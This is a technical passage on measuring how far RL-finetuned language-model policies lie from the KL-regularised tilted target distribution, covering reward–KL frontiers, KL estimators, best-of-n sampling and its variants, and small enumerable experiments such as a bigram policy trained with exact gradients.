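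For the toxic stories, Zhao and colleagues computed the bounds with 500 texts, took the midpoint, and averaged over 2,000 samples from each policy and 2,000 exact samples from the target. The 95% confidence intervals were generally between 0.05 and 0.10 nats, narrow enough to measure policies trained with PPO, one of which was about 1 nat from the target. Drawing the exact samples took most of the effort. Without them, the reverse KL can still be estimated from policy samples and a lower bound on $\log Z$, but the estimate will tend to be too small, making the policy look closer to the target than it is. For the forward KL, a reweighted pool can replace the target samples, but it is biased and needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)}$ draws.

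## Which measurements reveal the gap, and which hide it?

Training logs usually include the mean reward and the drift from the base model. Together with $\log Z$, they give the reverse KL to the tilted distribution exactly. Without $\log Z$, we can only use them to rank policies, and when β is small, a policy that has lost most of its valid outputs can look almost optimal.

### Penalised reward at a fixed β

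Regret is the amount by which a policy's objective falls short of the maximum, $\beta\log Z$. It equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as shown in the derivation of the tilted distribution. Two policies trained with the same β on the same prompts have the same $\log Z$, so the one with the higher penalised reward is closer to the target in reverse KL. Dividing the difference in penalised reward by β gives the difference in reverse KL. Penalised rewards at different values of β can't be compared this way, because $\log Z$ changes with β.

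Dymetman gives an example small enough to check by hand. The model has five possible outputs, with base probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are valid, so the base model gives a valid output half the time. He compares four policies. The first is the filtered model, and the second always gives output 1. The third, which I call leaky in the table below, is the filtered model with 7% of its probability moved to invalid outputs. The fourth, which I call lopsided, gives an invalid output only 2% of the time but nearly always gives output 3.

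| | Filtered model | Point mass | Leaky | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of outputs 1–5 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Validity | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Drift (nats) | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.44 | 1.22 |
| Penalised reward, β = 0.2 | 0.861 | 0.539 | 0.842 | 0.735 |
| Reverse KL to π*, β = 0.2 | 0.007 | 1.62 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
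| Reverse KL to π*, β = 0.05 | 0.000 | 1.61 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Horizontal distance to the frontier | 0 | 1.61 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| Forward KL from the filtered model | 0 | ∞ | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Total variation from the filtered model | 0 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.05 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.50 |

At β = 0.2, the leaky policy's penalised reward is 0.107 higher than the lopsided policy's, so the leaky policy is 0.53 nats closer to the target. The experimenter also needs the maximum penalised reward, $\beta\log Z=0.863$, to calculate that the leaky policy is 0.10 nats from the target.

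A small β makes large distances hard to see in the penalised reward. At β = 0.01, the point mass scores 0.977 and the maximum is 0.993. That difference of 0.016 could easily be lost in the noise of a training curve, yet it corresponds to a distance of 1.61 nats. Dymetman shows that as β goes to zero, the objective values of fully valid policies converge, while the difference between their reverse KLs converges to the difference between their drifts.

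In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) plotted the reverse KL to the target in a case small enough to compute it. They trained on outputs from the base model instead of the policy's own. A standard policy gradient with a KL penalty generally failed to converge to $\pi^*$, while their proposed algorithm did converge. Someone who saw only the penalised reward without knowing its maximum could have taken a levelled-off curve for success in both cases.

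Their algorithm uses a property of the optimum that also lets us check a policy without knowing $\log Z$. When $q=\pi^*$, the quantity $r(y)-\beta\log(q(y)/\pi_0(y))$ equals $\beta\log Z$ for every output, so if it varies between outputs, the policy has not reached the target. A constant value shows that the policy has reached the target only if the outputs come from a distribution that covers everything the base model can produce. The point mass passes this check on its own samples because it has only one output.

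### Distance on a reward–KL plot

Write $R(q)$ for the mean reward of a policy, $D(q)$ for its drift, and $\pi_\lambda$ for the tilted distribution of strength $\lambda=1/\beta$. Dividing the regret by β gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)=\log Z_\lambda+D(q)-\lambda R(q).$$

For $q=\pi_\lambda$ the left side is zero. Subtracting that case removes $\log Z_\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)=D(q)-D(\pi_\lambda)-\lambda\,[R(q)-R(\pi_\lambda)].$$

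If the policy and the tilted distribution have the same mean reward, the last term vanishes, which leaves the frontier identity:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)=D(q)-D(\pi_\lambda).$$

On a plot with drift on the horizontal axis and mean reward on the vertical axis, the tilted distributions trace out the reward–KL frontier. The horizontal distance from a policy to this curve is the reverse KL, in nats, from the policy to the tilted distribution with the same mean reward. The vertical distance, divided by β, is the reverse KL to the tilted distribution with the same drift. Both results also hold for averages over many prompts, as long as each point on the frontier uses the same β for every prompt.

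The point mass in the example has a mean reward of 1, which a tilted distribution reaches only in the limit, so the frontier model with the same mean reward is the filtered model. The point mass has a drift of $\ln 10=2.30$ nats, and the filtered model has a drift of $\ln 2=0.69$ nats. The difference of 1.61 nats matches the reverse KL computed directly, $\ln(1/0.20)$. The forward KL is infinite because the point mass never produces outputs 2 or 3.

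The frontier distance answers a slightly different question from the regret. Let $\lambda'$ be the strength at which the tilted distribution has the policy's mean reward. Combining the equations above gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\lambda'})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\lambda'}\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term is the horizontal distance to the frontier, and the second comes from tilting by the wrong amount. Since the second term is never negative, the horizontal distance is the smallest reverse KL from the policy to any tilted version of the base model. It is therefore more relevant to the conditioning hypothesis, which does not depend on whether training reached the nominal β. At β = 0.05, the leaky policy is 1.15 nats from the target, but almost all of this comes from tilting by the wrong amount, since the policy is within 0.001 nats of the tilted distribution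 at β = 0.39. The lopsided policy is closer to the nominal target, at 0.93 nats, but it is at least 0.63 nats from the tilted distribution at every β.

All of this requires the exact frontier, but many published plots instead draw a frontier through the best trained models. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained 18 models with each of two KL estimators and found that 76% of the points on the combined frontier came from the estimator with less variance. That is good evidence that the lower-variance estimator trains better models, but the exact frontier could still lie well to the left of all 36 models. The same caution applies to published frontiers for DPO and PPO.

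### Why validity outweighs variety at small β

At β = 0.2, reverse KL puts the leaky policy ahead of the lopsided one. At β = 0.05 the order reverses, although the lopsided policy is much further from the filtered model in total variation (0.54 against 0.07). To see why, split the reverse KL into a part about how often the policy passes and a part about which outputs it gives. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove such a split for mixtures whose components share no outputs, and passing and failing outputs fit that description. If the policy has validity $v$ and the target has validity $v^*$, then

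$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)=v\log\frac{v}{v^*}+(1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{1-v^*}+v\,K_{\text{pass}}+(1-v)\,K_{\text{fail}}.$$

Here $K_{\text{pass}}$ is the reverse KL between the policy and the base model when both are conditioned on passing, and $K_{\text{fail}}$ is the same quantity conditioned on failing. Neither depends on β, but the first two terms do, because the target's failure rate $1-v^*$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-1/\beta}$. Each extra percentage point of failures therefore adds about $0.01/\beta$ nats, which is 0.2 nats at β = 0.05 and 1 nat at β = 0.01.

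The lopsided policy fails five percentage points less often than the leaky one but drifts 0.78 nats further. These differences offset each other at β = 0.064, and below that the lopsided policy is closer to the target in reverse KL. The point mass is also closer than the leaky policy below β = 0.038, and closer than the lopsided one below 0.019. The filtered model is still closer than all three, so this ranking does no harm if the network can represent the filtered model. If it can't, the ranking produces the loss of variety that Dymetman predicts and finds in his experiment with a restricted bigram model.

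### Measuring distance to the filtered model

As β goes to zero, the cost of a failure grows without limit, so reverse KL cannot measure distance to the filtered model itself. Forward KL treats failures far more gently:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filtered}}\,\|\,q)=-\log v+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filtered}}\,\|\,q_{\text{pass}}),$$

where $q_{\text{pass}}$ is the policy conditioned on passing. A 7% failure rate costs 0.07 nats. On this measure the leaky policy scores 0.07 and the lopsided one 0.91, in line with total variation.

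The formula also gives Dymetman's limit results. A tilted distribution has exactly the filtered model's proportions among passing outputs, so the second term is zero. If the base model passes with probability $A$, the forward KL from the filtered model to the tilted one is

$$-\log v^*=\log\!\left(1+\frac{1-A}{A}\,e^{-1/\beta}\right),$$

and the total variation distance is simply the tilted distribution's failure rate. Both go to zero with β. In the five-output example they are already about 0.007 at β = 0.2.

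Forward KL has the opposite weakness from reverse KL. If a policy has the right proportions among valid outputs but fails half the time, its forward KL is only 0.69 nats, though most users would consider that failure rate a serious defect. Reporting validity separately and comparing only the valid outputs avoids both problems. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) do this in *PosteriorBench* for samplers that imitate a model conditioned on a rare behaviour, such as writing a profane word. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and kept those that showed the behaviour as exact samples from the target. The benchmark requires a sampler to produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time, then measures both KL divergences between its successful outputs and the target, using forward KL for coverage and reverse KL for realism.

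A single output that the sampler can never produce makes the forward KL infinite, so Xun and colleagues cap the log-ratio for each reference output at 50 nats before averaging. With this cap, the point mass in the five-output example scores 39.7. With a cap of 10, it would score 7.7. The score of a policy that drops outputs therefore depends mainly on the cap and the share of the target that is missing. Xun and colleagues report that their comparisons between methods are insensitive to the choice of cap. In one comparison, a model steered by adding a vector to its internal activations scored 50.0, which means practically every reference output hit the cap and the score could not have risen if the model had been worse.

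### Total variation, entropy, pass@k and bad outputs

Total variation limits how wrong the policy's frequencies can be in percentage points, but it barely limits how wrong they can be as ratios. Suppose a policy gives the five outputs probabilities 0.001, 0.5, 0.499, 0 and 0. Its total variation distance from the filtered model is 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the base model, because all the probability on invalid outputs has moved to valid ones. But it has nearly eliminated output 1, which should make up a fifth of its answers, and the forward KL has risen from 0.69 to 0.89. Dymetman observes the same pattern in his bigram runs, where total variation improves for a while as forward KL steadily worsens.

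Total variation also saturates on long outputs. Suppose a policy makes a series of independent yes/no choices with probabilities 60/40 where the target has 50/50. After 100 choices, the reverse KL is 2.0 nats and the total variation is about 0.68. After 1,000 choices, the reverse KL is 20 nats and the total variation is above 0.99, so total variation can barely change after that, however much worse the policy gets.

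Entropy, the average of $-\log q(y)$ over the policy's outputs, is easy to estimate and needs neither the reward nor $\log Z$. A low value is ambiguous because the exact target usually has less entropy than the base model. In the example, filtering reduces entropy from 1.57 to 1.05 nats. The leaky policy has 1.28 nats, more than the filtered model, because entropy includes variety among wrong answers as well as right ones. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outputs are common, so swapping the filtered model's probabilities for outputs 1 and 2 would leave it unchanged. Entropy is useful for detecting collapse if the target's entropy is known, but is otherwise a poor measure of distance.

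Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers passes. For a single prompt it equals $1-(1-v)^k$, which depends only on the validity $v$, so the point mass and the filtered model both score 1 at every $k$. It becomes informative when averaged over many prompts. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training produces a policy that always solves the first and never the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

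Pass@$k$ can therefore show that a model differs from the exact target, but not that it matches. With a pass/fail reward, tilting raises the pass rate on every prompt where the base model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, so the exact target cannot have a lower pass@$k$ than the base model at any $k$. Dymetman cites several studies in which trained models fall below the base model at large $k$. Unless sampling noise explains the drop, these models cannot be tilted distributions for that reward. A model that stays above the base model may still have lost most of the base model's ways of solving each problem.

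The mean reward can also hide differences in the probability of very bad outputs. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The outputs were short enough that they could calculate the total probability of completions containing a listed bad word. PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. A method that searched for low-reward outputs and made them less likely reduced it much further, with nearly identical mean reward.

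KL can miss this difference as well, since rare outputs contribute little to it. But a low probability of bad outputs does not show that a policy is close to the tilted distribution, which assigns those outputs a specific probability. A policy that produces them far less often than the tilted distribution does is safer in that respect but further from the target. For longer texts, the probability of bad outputs has to be estimated, and estimators can be badly wrong about rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance-sampling methods that search over inputs often give estimates of zero for the rarest events, while another method overestimates their probability.

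### Errors in sampled KL estimates

For a real model, the experimenter has to estimate KL from samples. Counting how often each output appears does not work. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) points out that the KL from a distribution to its own sample frequencies is infinite in expectation at any sample size, because the sample may miss a possible outcome. Counting is unnecessary, however, because language models provide the probability of each sampled text.

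The plain estimator of drift averages $\log(q(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over samples from the policy. It is unbiased, but on a small sample it can come out negative, which a true KL never is. A popular alternative, known as K3, adds a correction that averages to zero. With $\rho(y)=\pi_0(y)/q(y)$, it is

$$\text{K3}=\rho(y)-1-\log\rho(y).$$

K3 is never negative, but its correction term averages to zero only if the policy can produce everything the base model can. For the point mass, $\rho$ is always 0.10, so K3 gives a drift of 1.40 nats instead of the true 2.30. The missing 0.90 is the total probability that the base model assigns to outputs the policy no longer produces.

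A policy that has almost dropped some outputs causes a similar error in finite samples. Suppose the policy produces those outputs once in 10,000 draws and the base model produces them half the time. About nine out of ten batches of 1,000 draws miss them, and in those batches K3 is 0.5 nats too low. When one appears, it adds about 5 nats to K3's batch average. The plain estimator hardly changes whether or not one appears.

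Amini and colleagues found errors of this kind in practice. They used DPO to train a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, the plain estimator gave a drift of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. K3's high variance came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the trained model rarely. Amini and colleagues attribute K3's lower estimate to numerical instability, but it would also be too low if the samples missed a large part of the base model's distribution.

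One recommended estimator computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled text, then adds these values up. It uses probabilities that the models already compute, and its estimates cannot be negative. It reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes a variant that needs less computation, which calculates the KL terms exactly for the $k$ most likely tokens at each position and estimates the rest by sampling.

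Amini and colleagues also claim that their estimator never has more variance than the plain one. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, and a simple one can also be built from the filtered model. Suppose the base model starts with "a" 80% of the time and "b" 20% of the time, then continues to a valid output with probability 0.25 after "a" and 1 after "b". Each of the two valid outputs has base probability 0.2, so the filtered model produces each one half the time. The plain estimator returns $\log(0.5/0.2)=0.92$ on every sample, so it has no variance. The token-by-token estimator returns 1.61 after "a" and 0.22 after "b", which gives the same average but more variance. Such exceptions seem to be uncommon in trained models. Re and colleagues found that the token-by-token estimator had lower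 variance in every configuration they tested, and the largest reduction was equivalent to using 17 times as many samples. They also show how to combine the two estimators so that, with the best weighting, the result is never worse than the plain one.

A training run can estimate the KL accurately and still penalise it incorrectly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examines the plain estimator and K3, each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss. Only the plain estimator in the reward gives an unbiased gradient of the KL between whole outputs. When the plain estimator is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so the run has no effective KL penalty even though the logged KL looks reasonable. A policy from such a run may be far from the tilted distribution at the nominal β simply because training optimised a different objective, in which case its distance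 to the frontier is the fairer measure.

Computing the drift and the reward on the same samples gives a less noisy estimate of the reverse KL to the target. Near the target, $\log(q/\pi_0)$ and $r/\beta$ rise and fall together, so most of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is about twice the KL. With 1,000 samples and an exact $\log Z$, a gap of 0.02 nats therefore has a standard error of about 0.006. If the two terms came from separate samples, with a reward standard deviation of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the standard error would be about 0.09, several times the gap. Distances read off a reward–KL plot are also sensitive to errors in the mean reward, because each extra unit of reward along the frontier requires $1/\beta$ more nats of drift. At $\beta = 0.05$, an error of 0.01 in a policy's mean reward shifts its apparent distance by 0.2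 nats.

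## Can best-of-n sampling stand in for the exact distribution?

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no training, no token probabilities, and no knowledge of the highest possible reward. Its KL divergence from the base model has a simple formula, $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so experimenters can put it on a reward–KL plot without estimating any KL. This makes it a popular baseline for trained policies. It is less dependable as a substitute for the exact target. It comes very close to the distribution tilted by each output's rank, but it can be a nat or more from the distribution tilted by the raw reward.

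### The drift formula and its limits

Let the rank $u(y)$ be the probability that a fresh draw from the base model scores no higher than $y$. If outputs never tie and each one is very rare, ranks under the base model are uniform on $[0,1]$. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density $nu^{n-1}$, so the best-of-n policy is

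$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=\pi_0(y)\,n\,u(y)^{n-1}.$$

Its drift is the average of $\ln n+(n-1)\ln u$. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ under this density, the drift is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or 0.636 nats for $n=4$ and 5.91 nats for $n=1{,}000$.

Many papers used this formula as if it were always exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it overstates the true drift for any $n$ above 1 when the set of possible outputs is finite, because the same output can be drawn more than once. In the paper's simplest example, the base model gives two outputs with equal probability, and one is better. Best-of-4 returns the better one with probability 15/16, since it fails only if all four draws miss it. The true drift is then 0.459 nats, but the formula gives 0.636. As $n$ grows, the true drift levels off at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, while the formula's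 value grows without limit.

The error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no output has a base probability above $\delta$. At $n=4$, the error is below 0.00003 nats if every output is rarer than one in a million. At $n=1{,}000$, the bound guarantees an error below 0.02 nats only if every output is rarer than one in 100 million. Long answers are usually that rare, but short factual ones often are not. Beirami and colleagues checked a few hand-picked prompts on Gemma 9B IT, a nine-billion-parameter chat model. For low-entropy prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already gave values well above the true drift at $n$ of about 20. They propose an estimator that uses the base model's probability of the selected output. It gives 0.499 nats in the two-output example, and it followed the exact drift closely in their numerical tests.

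Overstating the drift makes best-of-n look further from the reward–KL frontier than it is. With only two outputs, any policy that raises the probability of the better one without making it certain is a tilted distribution for some β. Best-of-4 is therefore on the frontier in this example, but the formula would put it 0.18 nats away.

### Tilting by rank

Now suppose the reward is the rank itself, uniform on $[0,1]$. Best-of-4 has a mean reward of $4/5=0.80$, which is also its probability of beating a fresh draw from the base model. The tilted distribution with β = 0.208 has the same mean and a drift of 0.617 nats. Best-of-4 drifts 0.019 nats further, and by the frontier identity this excess is the reverse KL from best-of-4 to that tilted distribution. The forward KL is 0.041 nats. The reverse KL is largest at $n=3$, at 0.023 nats, and then shrinks roughly as $1/(2n^2)$, to 0.002 nats at $n=16$.

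Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with redrawing until an output passes a reward threshold. The threshold rule matches the tilted distribution less closely. A threshold that admits the top 40% of outputs also gives a mean rank of 0.80, and it takes only 2.5 draws on average. But its drift is $\ln 2.5=0.916$ nats, so it is 0.30 nats from the same tilted distribution.

The match is much worse for outputs that are rare under both distributions. Best-of-4 returns an output from the bottom tenth of the base model's outputs by reward only when all four draws land there, which happens once in 10,000 times. The tilted distribution produces such an output about once in 200 times. Using best-of-4 to predict how often an ideally trained model gives terrible answers would therefore underestimate the rate by a factor of about 50, despite the tiny KL.

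### Tilting by raw reward

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If the top answer's reward doubles, best-of-n does not change, but the tilted distribution does. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates the problem with three answers whose rewards are strongly skewed. The table works the case out for $n=4$. The "tilted by reward" column has the same mean reward as best-of-4, and the "tilted by rank" column has the same mean rank. (Single answers are common here, so the rank is the midpoint between the probability of scoring lower and the probability of scoring no higher.)

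| Answer | Reward | Base model | Best-of-4 | Tilted by reward | Tilted by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.016 | 0.75 | 0.316 | 0.553 | 0.318 |
| Middle | 0.164 | 0.20 | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.488 |
| Best | 0.820 | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.239 | 0.193 |
| Drift (nats) | | 0 | 0.425 | 0.213 | 0.424 |

Best-of-4 gives the middle answer half the time, even though that answer's reward is barely higher than the worst one's. Tilting by reward barely changes the middle answer's probability and puts the extra probability on the best answer. It reaches the same mean reward as best-of-4 with half the drift. Best-of-4 is therefore 0.21 nats from the reward-tilted distribution but only 0.0003 nats from the rank-tilted one. At $n=50$, the distance to the reward-tilted distribution falls to 0.06 nats because both policies give the best answer most of the time.

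Long texts may have no single best answer for both policies to converge to, and a larger $n$ can make the match worse. The next table gives the reverse KL from best-of-n to the reward-tilted distribution with the same mean reward, for three possible shapes of the base model's reward distribution.

| Rewards under the base model | n = 4 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.019 | 0.00005 | below 0.000001 |
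| Normal | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Exponential (long upper tail) | 0.29 | 1.07 | 1.44 |

The gap depends on the upper tail, because the reward tilt can give a lot of probability to a few outputs with exceptional rewards, while best-of-n depends only on how the rewards rank. Real reward scores may not follow any of these shapes. Aouad and colleagues plotted the scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side. That suggests a smaller gap than in the normal row, though skewness alone doesn't determine the upper tail.

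When rewards are pass/fail and best-of-n breaks ties at random, its output distribution is exactly a tilted distribution. Like tilting, it raises validity without changing the proportions among passing outputs or among failing ones. But the equivalent β varies by prompt. With $n=10$, a prompt that the base model passes 10% of the time reaches 65% validity, equivalent to β = 0.35, while one that it passes half the time reaches 99.9%, equivalent to β = 0.14. Best-of-n is therefore on the frontier for each prompt but not for the average over prompts, because each point on the average frontier uses the same β for all prompts.

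### Randomising the number of draws

Best-of-n also offers only a fixed series of strengths, since $n$ is a whole number. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, address this with Best-of-Poisson, which makes $n$ random. It takes one draw plus a further number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, then keeps the best. With uniform rewards, the chance that all draws rank below $u$ is $u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$, and differentiating gives the density

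$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

This is an exponential tilt multiplied by a factor that changes slowly with $u$. Khalaf and colleagues found numerically that its drift exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same mean by at most 0.007 nats. For a mean of 0.80, which takes 4.7 draws on average, their formula gives an excess of about 0.0007 nats.

This difference disappears if the experimenter takes the number of draws, $n$, from the Poisson distribution and picks again whenever it is zero, instead of adding a guaranteed draw. The chance that all draws rank below $u$ is then $(e^{\mu u}-1)/(e^{\mu}-1)$, and its derivative is exactly the density of the tilted distribution with λ = μ. So when the reward is a uniform rank, randomising $n$ in this way samples the exact target.

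Best-of-Poisson uses only the order of the scores, so it approximates the optimum of RLHF when the training reward is a rank, but not generally when training uses raw scores. Khalaf and colleagues say that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, because one can convert any scores into ranks first. The conversion makes the calculations valid, but it also changes the target distribution.

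### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n does use the raw scores. It draws $n$ outputs, weights them as in self-normalised importance sampling, and returns one at random according to the weights. If $n$ stays fixed and β goes to zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. If β stays fixed and $n$ grows, it converges to the tilted distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining distance:

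$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{n,\beta})\le\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r/\beta})}{n\,Z^2}\right),$$

where $\pi_{n,\beta}$ is the soft best-of-n policy and the variance is over the base model's outputs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))/n$, whatever their distribution. At β = 0.5, 100 draws guarantee a forward KL below 0.014 nats. At β = 0.1, the same guarantee needs about 55,000 draws just to get below 0.1 nats. This worst case can be very pessimistic. For uniform rewards at β = 0.1, the first bound already gives 0.039 nats with 100 draws.

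The paper also argues that the $1/n$ rate cannot be improved in general, but direct calculation gives a faster rate in a simple case. With two equally likely answers, rewards of 0 and 1, and β chosen so that $e^{1/\beta}=3$, the forward KL is 0.035 nats at $n=2$, 0.0077 at $n=4$ and 0.0017 at $n=8$, so each doubling of $n$ cuts it by more than a factor of four. This is expected because the bias of a reweighted pool shrinks as $1/n$ and KL is roughly quadratic in small errors. The upper bound still holds, but it can greatly overstate the number of draws needed.

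Soft selection can also give better answers than best-of-n when the reward is a poor proxy for quality. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) generated responses with a one-billion-parameter model and selected among them using either a strong or a weak reward model. Another language model served as the judge of true quality. With the weak reward model, best-of-n produced worse answers at large $n$, and the loss of quality was smaller with soft selection. This is a reason to prefer a gentler tilt when the proxy is weak, but the experiment did not measure how far either method was from its target.

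### Best-of-n and tilting on the same responses

Aouad and colleagues also applied best-of-n to the pools of 8,192 responses that they tilted. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they increased $n$ up to 8,192 and, separately, increased the strength of the tilt, and recorded the highest gold reward each method reached.

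For both methods, the peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled pairs. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variance that this curve explains. The noisy labels came from a Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them.

| Proxy reward model | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
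| 1.7 billion parameters | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion parameters | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The two methods agree even where the curve is not the best choice. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, a plain $\log M$ curve fits slightly better under both methods.

This is good evidence that best-of-n can replace tilting in a study of how reward grows with data, but much weaker evidence that the two policies are close. Each fit has its own intercept and slope, so two methods could have nearly the same $R^2$ and reach different rewards. The peaks may also occur at different drifts. Aouad and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain of any policy is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$, where $K$ is its drift and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a prompt.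 Policies that are far apart can therefore have the same limit. The distance between the two policies could be computed from the pools, since both assign known probabilities to the same responses, but the study doesn't report it.

### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n needs $n$ draws for every answer, so developers have tried to train models to reproduce its behaviour with only one. Meta used best-of-n outputs as examples for further fine-tuning of Llama 2, a model family it released in 2023. In 2024, three methods called BoNBoN, BOND and variational best-of-n trained models to match the best-of-n distribution itself. Beirami and colleagues identify converting rewards to ranks as the key to this kind of distillation. They also note that these methods use the formula for $\pi^{(n)}$ at fractional values of $n$, which allows a continuous range of strengths, whereas actual best-of-n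 sampling requires a whole number of draws.

The formula also provides a way to measure what remains of the difference after training. When single outputs are rare, the reverse KL from a policy $q$ to best-of-n is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^{(n)})=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)-(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ln u]-\ln n.$$

Best-of-n is therefore a tilted distribution, with $\ln u$ as the reward, λ = $n-1$ and $Z=1/n$. This makes it a convenient test for a training algorithm, because the partition function is known and an exact sample takes only $n$ draws from the base model. For $n=4$, the base model is 1.61 nats from this target, so a policy trained towards it should end up much closer than that.

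The main difficulty is estimating the ranks. An experimenter can estimate $u(y)$ as the share of a pool of base-model outputs that score no higher than $y$. But if $y$ scores below the whole pool, the estimate is zero and its logarithm is infinite. This happens less often with large pools, and it matters most early in training, when the policy still produces many poor outputs.

A policy distilled from best-of-n also differs from the reward-tilted distribution because best-of-n itself does. If the raw rewards are normally distributed and $n=100$, even a policy that imitates best-of-n perfectly is 0.47 nats from the tilted distribution with the same mean reward.

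## What do experiments find when every output can be listed?

If a model can produce only a few dozen outputs, an experimenter can compute the tilted distribution, the policy and the distance between them without sampling. The gradients can be exact too, in which case noise and missing data can't cause a gap, and any gap must come from the model family, the objective or the optimiser. With slightly longer outputs, some quantities can still be computed exactly, but perhaps not the distance to the target.

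### A bigram policy trained with exact gradients

In the five-output example, Dymetman compared policies he had chosen by hand. In a further experiment, he trained policies to write three-token outputs using the tokens 0, 1 and 2. An output passes if its last token matches its first, so nine of the 27 possible outputs pass. The base model has random parameters, and its probabilities for each token depend on all the tokens before it. In the main run, about 35% of its samples pass.

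The policy is a bigram model, so each token depends only on the one just before it. The last token has to match the first, but the model cannot condition on the first token when generating the last. No bigram model can therefore exactly represent the filtered model or the tilted distributions. The policy has 21 parameters and is trained by 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on the KL-penalised objective, starting from the closest bigram approximation to the base model. Every expectation, divergence and gradient is an exact sum over the 27 outputs.

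The table shows what the policy had learned at five values of β in the main run.

| β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 outputs |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

At β = 0.2, the policy mostly repeats its first token twice, which a bigram can do by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1 and below, it almost always outputs 000. The filtered model spreads its probability over all nine passing outputs and has an entropy of about 2.0 nats.

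Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random base models, whose pass rates ranged from 25% to 42%. At β = 0.02, the trained policies had a mean validity of 0.996 and a mean entropy of 0.23 nats. Their total variation distance from the filtered model averaged 0.70, and the forward KL averaged 5.86 nats. He then searched the same bigram family for the policies closest to the filtered model. The best ones by forward KL averaged 0.95 nats, and the best ones by total variation averaged 0.36. (The forward KL search is certain to find the optimum because the problem is convex. The total variation search is not, so even closer policies may exist.)

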